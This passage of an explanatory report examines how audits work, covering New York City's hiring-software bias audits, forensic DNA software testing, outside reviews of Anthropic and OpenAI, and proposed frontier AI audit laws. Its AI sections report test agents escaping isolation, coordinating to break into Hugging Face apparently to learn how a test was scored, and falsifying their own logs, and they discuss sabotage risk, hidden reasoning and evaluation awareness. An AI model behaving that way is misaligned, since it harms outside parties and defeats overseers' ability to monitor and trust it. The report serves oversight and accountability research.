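In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups frequently asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry groups asked to keep it. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) report that people who knew the drafting process blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for weakening the definition.

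### What auditors could see

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many had trouble getting the data needed for audits. The employer needs the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and vendors were reluctant to release sensitive data or details of their systems. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made access harder. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get what the audit required.

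The same auditor said that the city's guidance barely covered how to sample data, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results". An operator choosing which files to show an inspector poses the same problem, but here the auditor could also choose the records. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as it discloses the choice. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

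Data on applicants' race or sex sometimes did not exist. The rules forbid auditors to guess either, but interviewees said guessing continued, often based on names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. An audit based on that assumption cannot show whether the tool rejected more women than men.

Auditors also disagreed about what their job was. Groves and colleagues identified four kinds of service: preparing a company for its audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to reduce bias, and certifying that someone else had done the audit properly. Some people thought an auditor could give advice and remain independent. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and did not call themselves auditors because they also wanted to give advice, which paid better. Some employers had another of their own departments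 do the audit. The law does not specify the auditor's role, so auditors and their clients had to define it themselves.

The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur but not of how common they are. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and those who accepted may differ from the rest.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

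| Feature of the audit | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.80 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires one | 86% |

The second row shows how differently auditors calculated the same simple measure. The denominator should be the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Many auditors evidently divided by another group's rate.

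The 53% in the first row is the share of audits with at least one ratio below 0.80, while the earlier study counted individual ratios and found only nine of 386 below that level. Each audit contains many ratios, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, partly because auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools fall below 0.80 and that some clients had paid for audits they never posted. The larger sample suggests that plenty of employers do publish at least one low ratio, which makes wholesale concealment less likely but doesn't show how many unfavourable audits stayed private.

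Missing data can make the published ratio unreliable. Suppose a tool advances 38 of 100 women and 40% of men, which gives women a ratio of 0.95. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 38 ÷ 150, or about 25%, and the ratio would fall to 0.63. If the tool advanced them instead, the ratio would rise to 1.47.

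Gerchick and colleagues calculated this for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%. Many of the reassuring ratios therefore have little support, although the missing data do not show that the tools were biased.

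Some audits used no real applicants. The rules allow test data when an employer has too little historical data, and about 16% of the reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. With enough invented applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Even an audit based on historical data may reveal little about a particular employer, because the rules let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool.

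### One violation or seventeen

Enforcement depends on complaints, but applicants may not know that software rejected them, and they cannot tell whether the law covers that software. As far as Wright and colleagues knew in 2024, nobody had complained to DCWP, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

The New York State Comptroller then audited how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of DCWP's reviews of employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

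RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that DCWP had missed. DCWP had found one. GLACIS (2026), a vendor, also reports the figures as one and 17. If the state auditors were right about all 17, the city had detected about 6% of the problems. The word "potential" matters because employers have so much freedom to argue that their tools are exempt. Even so, DCWP's low count is better evidence of weak reviews than of compliant employers.

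DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI Consulting told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, but it sells these audits and has an interest in employers expecting stronger enforcement.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may produce useful information, but it will not make any employer publish an audit. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the enforcement gaps. Its paper also describes amendments to Illinois law, effective from 1 January 2026, that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. New York's audit law only requires employers to measure and disclose such discrimination.

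### DNA software and audit washing

A detailed written standard can also produce weak audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines software that US forensic laboratories use to help judge whether a suspect's DNA is present in a crime scene sample. A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests, which the researchers treat as audits.

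One of the standard's main aims is to limit the software's use to the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown that it works. In at least two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

The researchers read five audit reports from four laboratories. All five could count as compliant with the standard, but none used the failures seen in testing to set limits on use. The reports also left out important parts of the process. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed DNA to a sample, and a wrong estimate can make the result unreliable. Two laboratories ran their tests with the true number, which an analyst in a real case does not know. New York City's forensic laboratory did use estimates, and they were too low for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people.

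Jin and colleagues trace the gap to the standard's wording, which often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a subject. Laboratories can do this with little or no testing. For example, a laboratory could meet a requirement to choose suitable samples by stating that its samples were suitable.

The researchers read each requirement as permissively as possible, and an official assessor might be stricter. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only one of the five contains a claim of compliance with it. All five concern the same program, which its makers say 91 American laboratories use. The study therefore shows what the standard allows but not how often laboratories take advantage of it.

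Jin and colleagues relate their findings to audit washing, in which a poor audit lends false credibility to an inadequate system. Audit washing depends on somebody believing the result, which distinguishes it from a ceremonial inspection. Hardly anyone trusted Gujarat's ceremonial pollution audits, so they misled few people. Judges may be more trusting. In one federal case, the court counted the DNA software's compliance with standards in favour of admitting its results.

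Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark or ask for a verdict, but companies have still announced that they passed. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. A third auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

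### The case for a first attempt

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like the first pancake, which always turns out badly but is needed to make the others better. This defence is reasonable, because the law led employers and vendors to publish bias results for more than a hundred uses of hiring software on public websites. Gerchick and colleagues have turned these results into an open dataset that other researchers can use, and they could criticise the audits only because the results were public.

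The law may also have changed what some employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. An auditor said clients had begun to think more seriously about responsible use of AI. Wright and colleagues, though critical of the law, expect it to do the most good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. But giving up a biased tool helps applicants only if the people who replace it are fairer, and the law requires no figures on human reviewers.

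The defence is a weaker argument for leaving known faults unfixed. Building the dataset took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers overwrite last year's audit with the new one. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a 2024 report. A public archive and a standard format would be cheap to introduce. Wright and colleagues also recommend that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer describes its use, which would remove most of the doubt about who must comply.

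They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would be harder to get right, because an employer whose tool scored 0.70 would have even more reason to hide the result unless the law also protected employers who published such results and fixed the problem.

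## Outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

New York requires some employers to obtain a bias audit every year, but the frontier AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have largely decided for themselves what outsiders may examine and when. By the end of November 2026, outsiders had reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments about risk and one serious incident at OpenAI. There was no public sign that anyone periodically visited either company to check its safety procedures against a fixed list.

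### METR and Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might commit sabotage, meaning that it acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's own safety policy might later impose. It considers nine routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and relies on three general claims:

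1. Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic asked METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, to review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at the company, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about how much the model could do on its own. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and on calls.

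METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why, but METR could not publish the answers. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, so a reusable checklist exists, but the developer fills it in, much as a tanker operator completes a questionnaire before the inspector comes aboard.

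In one of those answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to omit them instead of giving them up, and staff who monitor its reasoning would then see nothing wrong. An inspector who only filed Anthropic's answer would have recorded a pass, but METR asked for details. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

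METR also tried to check the answers against what Anthropic's staff believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR managed to interview only one person before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, because if one in ten well-informed employees would have contradicted an answer, it would have missed the problem nine times out of ten.

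METR's final review raised three significant objections and nine minor ones:

- The model might conceal a bad motive without ever reasoning about it in writing.
- It might recognise when it was being tested and behave well for that reason, a problem known as evaluation awareness.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

The other nine were smaller points about reasoning or missing detail. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

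This conclusion depended on several things that METR took on trust. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model than into earlier ones, and it relied on Anthropic's statement that no whistleblower had reported a relevant breach of the company's safety policy. It also advised Anthropic to do more to collect and document incidents, so that a claim of finding none would be more convincing. A low number of incidents, like a low count of deficiencies, means little unless somebody has looked for them. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

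METR (2026) repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 and in March 2026 again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered several supporting claims weak, however, and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A review completed before the release could not have used that evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with the risk of AI automating research and development.

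### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

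OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover and agreed with METR on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour originated in training, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. METR's report therefore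 explains the agents' conduct in detail but does not show whether OpenAI's staff had followed the company's procedures.

The Decoder reported that METR had described, shortly before the investigation, what access a thorough investigation would need. The investigators got some of that access.

| Access METR considered necessary | Access the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | They could not run the main one, which OpenAI said it had deactivated |
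| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps in most of them |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI chose which transcripts the investigators saw, a familiar problem when an operator supplies records to an inspector. It had planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in their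 files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Although OpenAI had still picked the records, this test gave the investigators an independent reason to think that few were missing.

The investigators could not be sure that the records were accurate. Some agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own logs, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The entries the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they relied on the company's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. They saw no sign that it had.

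The amount of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they expected that others remained. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

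METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### How these reviews differ from regular inspection

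Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to examine every alert from its monitoring system within a day. Someone reviewing a claim about risk might ask how accurate the monitor is. After an incident, an investigator would ask whether staff had ignored an alert that could have prevented it. An inspector would draw 30 alerts at random from the past three months, check how quickly staff examined each, and return three months later to do the same with another 30.

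Of the three, only the inspector would learn how often staff follow the rule on ordinary days and whether they are improving. METR's reviews of Anthropic began with documents Anthropic had written, and the investigation at OpenAI began with a disaster. The outsiders did not come in on a schedule in either case, and no fixed list of requirements determined what they had to examine. Such reviews may be repeated, as METR's were at Anthropic, but repeating them does not show whether staff complied in between unless someone checks.

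Expert reviews also have advantages over checklist inspections. METR could challenge the logic of Anthropic's argument, whereas the NRC's inspectors at the NIST reactor could complete every item on their list without discovering the faulty refuelling procedure. In a young field, where nobody knows exactly which procedures prevent harm, a fixed list might direct attention to the wrong ones. Some researchers have proposed assurance levels, which would state how much confidence an audit supports, but neither company's reviews used them.

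### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 both companies promised something closer to continuous observation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats employee-level access as the central promise in both cases.

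Staff can make a special effort for a week much more easily than for several months, so a long stay could reduce this problem, which also affects hospital surveys. Evaluators who can read internal messages and talk to anyone might also find problems that managers don't know about. These benefits depend on what the evaluators may see and whom they may question.

Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work. CNBC (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to test parts of the arrangement with their own money. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluators had no agreed standards for access or reporting, and said that in the long run their funding should come from a common pool or from governments. Until then, Anthropic is paying its own evaluator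 under the Accenture contract, as audited firms did in the Gujarat pollution audits.

In September, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI said the work would also support its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

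| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
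| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its assessment of OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may request redactions. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

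Another condition bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the board's committee could learn of it, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

Apollo has more people and more time, but OpenAI limits which employees Apollo can question. Under its terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported researchers' complaints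 that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argued that they did not fulfil the September pledge. Transluce's announcement supports that reading. In it, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable to" that of an employee and says that it and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027. By the end of November OpenAI had signed contracts, but the assessors had not published any results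 from them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Early in October 2026, between the pledge and the contracts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In the same statement, reproduced in the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

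Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI did not end it, and METR was among the four assessors the company announced in November.

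OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the company had accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

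Both sides therefore link the dismissals to contact with outsiders, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules. Public information is not enough to settle this. The dismissals may affect other staff the same way whoever is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties, and an evaluator who depends on interviews will learn less if employees think a conversation could get them fired. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both confidential information and the employees.

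### Whether evaluators depend on goodwill

The evaluators are much smaller than the companies they review. CNBC reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, a large increase but still less than 1% of what the leading developers have raised. The free model access OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about 3% of METR's 2024 contributions. Three people carried out that investigation, whereas the Air Force sent at least 65 inspectors to a bomber wing for about the same number of days.

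Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. An evaluator funded by donations has less income at risk, but it can still lose access. METR acknowledged this in a footnote to its Hugging Face report, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

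METR deserves credit for the admission, which gives readers good reason to suspect that the wording was gentler than it might have been. Refusing payment does not remove the pressure. The factory audits suggested that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. At OpenAI the nonprofits work unpaid, but the company still decides who reviews it and what they may see.

Evaluators have still published unwelcome findings. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic and described OpenAI's incident in embarrassing detail, and OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they asked for it. This is evidence of independence, but it comes only from reviews that the companies agreed to, so it cannot show how often a developer avoids a review it expects to go badly.

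Another reply is that cooperation produces better information. Anthropic corrected its answer about training after METR asked a follow-up question, and a company that expected punishment might not have looked as hard. The argument is strongest while reviews are voluntary, because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has a stake in this argument because it promotes a licensing scheme for evaluators, but Anthropic also prefers pooled or government funding. A government could guarantee evaluators money and access without relying on a developer's goodwill, though it would still have to find enough people who can do the work.

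## Laws, bills and the White House accord on auditing frontier AI developers

As of early December 2026, no American law requires frontier AI developers to undergo an audit, so Anthropic and OpenAI can largely choose which outsiders examine them. Illinois will be the first state to require one, in 2028. California has made rules for auditors instead, New York relies on disclosure, and a more demanding federal bill is in committee. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

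| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who must undergo an audit, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law since 9 September 2026; auditors must register by 1 January 2029 | Nobody |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Signed on 18 September 2026; brings forward some deadlines in the two laws | Nobody |
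| New York's RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 and still in committee | Large developers every year; very large ones also at least every six months |
| EU AI Act | Law; the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 | Nobody on a schedule, but the Commission may evaluate a model |
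| White House accord | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | The six signatories, at no stated interval |

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, borrows much of its structure from New York's RAISE Act and California's transparency law, SB 53. These laws require large developers to report serious safety incidents and publish a framework describing how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the earlier laws, like parts of the EU's AI Act, rely on what developers write about themselves.

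Illinois adds a check on those documents by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Compliance includes implementing the developer's own framework, so the auditor has reason to look at conduct as well as paperwork. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits begin a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

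The reporting rules could make the audits more informative. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). An auditor could compare these reports with the developer's own logs and ask about any incident that appears in only one. This comparison is weaker than a back-check because the developer writes both, but the developer would have to falsify both consistently to defeat it.

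The act also sets requirements for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The developer hires its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. The developer also writes the framework, so a company that promises to test every model for ten dangers gives an auditor more to find fault with than one that promises to test for three.

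Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires such audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, although New York City requires employers to audit their hiring software for bias. Published frameworks still have some value because journalists, employees and officials can compare them with what happens. Without an audit, however, a breach may come to light only if it causes an incident or somebody reports it.

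### California's rules for auditors

California has started with the supply of auditors. AB 1405 will make it illegal from 2029 for an unregistered auditor to sell a "covered" AI audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A legal briefing carried by Mondaq sets out the conditions:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
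- It may not review its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.
- Its report must cover the scope, the results, the limits of the audit, the remedies for any deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety standards.
- It must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

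The ban on auditors reviewing their own work addresses a problem among New York's bias auditors, some of whom wanted to sell advice as well as judge the result. The ten-year archive would let an investigator see, after an accident, what the auditor had examined. Registration proves little about competence, because an auditor registers by submitting descriptions of its services, certifications and procedures.

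SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier for auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The state will designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must report annually on their methods, governance and funding sources.

Developers need not hire either kind of auditor, but SB 813 gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the company's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's briefing suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This could reward developers that look hard for problems. It could also reward those that find an undemanding auditor, unless judges examine, as the clause allows, what the auditor did and what the company did about the findings.

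Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order brings some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors during that year. Officials also had until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and verify their frameworks and risk assessments. The order raises the possibility of compulsory checks but does not require any. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

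### What the European Commission may do

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine a general-purpose model without relying on an auditor chosen by the developer. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the model's provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if these are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale risks posed by the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

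Under these powers, a developer cannot shop for a lenient evaluator. The Commission also decides when to use them, so a developer cannot count on a fixed date. But the act sets no minimum number of evaluations, so a developer could go years without one, and the power would then affect its conduct only if it feared being chosen. To check the staff's conduct as well as the model, the Commission would have to use its power to demand records too.

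### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American scheme is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It combines two kinds of audit. In an annual compliance audit, a third party determines whether a large developer has followed its own framework. In an assessment, an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough.

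A large developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Very large developers must undergo both audits.

The table compares them with the audits in Illinois and in the White House accord.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER assessment | White House accord |
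|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The developer's legal duties, including its own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer hires it | The developer, but pay may not depend on the result | The developer hires a licensed IVO; regulations will cover conflicts of interest | The company, on terms left open |
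| Access | The act sets requirements | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, but the developer may forbid copying | The same, with narrower limits for secrecy | No guarantee |
| Publication | The act sets requirements | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | None required |
| After a bad report | Penalties for violating the act | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaching the framework | The developer must respond in writing; an emergency order is possible if danger is imminent | A board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem |

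Three requirements could keep the assessment informative. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording first, as Anthropic and OpenAI could in METR's reviews. The IVO must also state any limits on its access. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days.

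The government may order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This could work as a back-check if a different organisation carries it out, but the bill does not require that or set a minimum number of such checks. It also does not limit how long a developer may keep the same IVO, although the Department of Commerce could add a limit in its regulations.

Under the follow-up rules, the IVO can accept promises, as the NRC did at Aerotest's reactor. After a critical assessment, a developer has 14 days to describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take", and the IVO then has a week to judge whether they are adequate. The IVO can therefore give a favourable opinion before the developer has done the work. The government may, but need not, order another assessment to check whether the developer kept its promise.

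Under this part of the bill, developers can be fined for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, missing a report or misleading the government, but not for a bad assessment alone. Regulations would have to specify when a developer must correct a weakness.

If the danger is imminent, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend work on the model or use of it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and disobeying would bring fines of up to $10 million a day. These sanctions are much stronger than those in any other American instrument, but they are reserved for emergencies.

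The bill's standard may be the hardest part to audit. It treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. An inspector can check whether staff ran a test, but can't look up the true benefits or the true risk in a file. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the model could, at worst, cause $10 trillion in damage. On a simple calculation, the model would be acceptable if the chance of that damage were below 1%. If the developer doubled its estimate of the benefits, the limit would rise to 2%, even though the model was no safer.

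In a compliance audit, auditors address a narrower question that they can answer with evidence. The weakness is that the developer writes the promises against which it is audited, though the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

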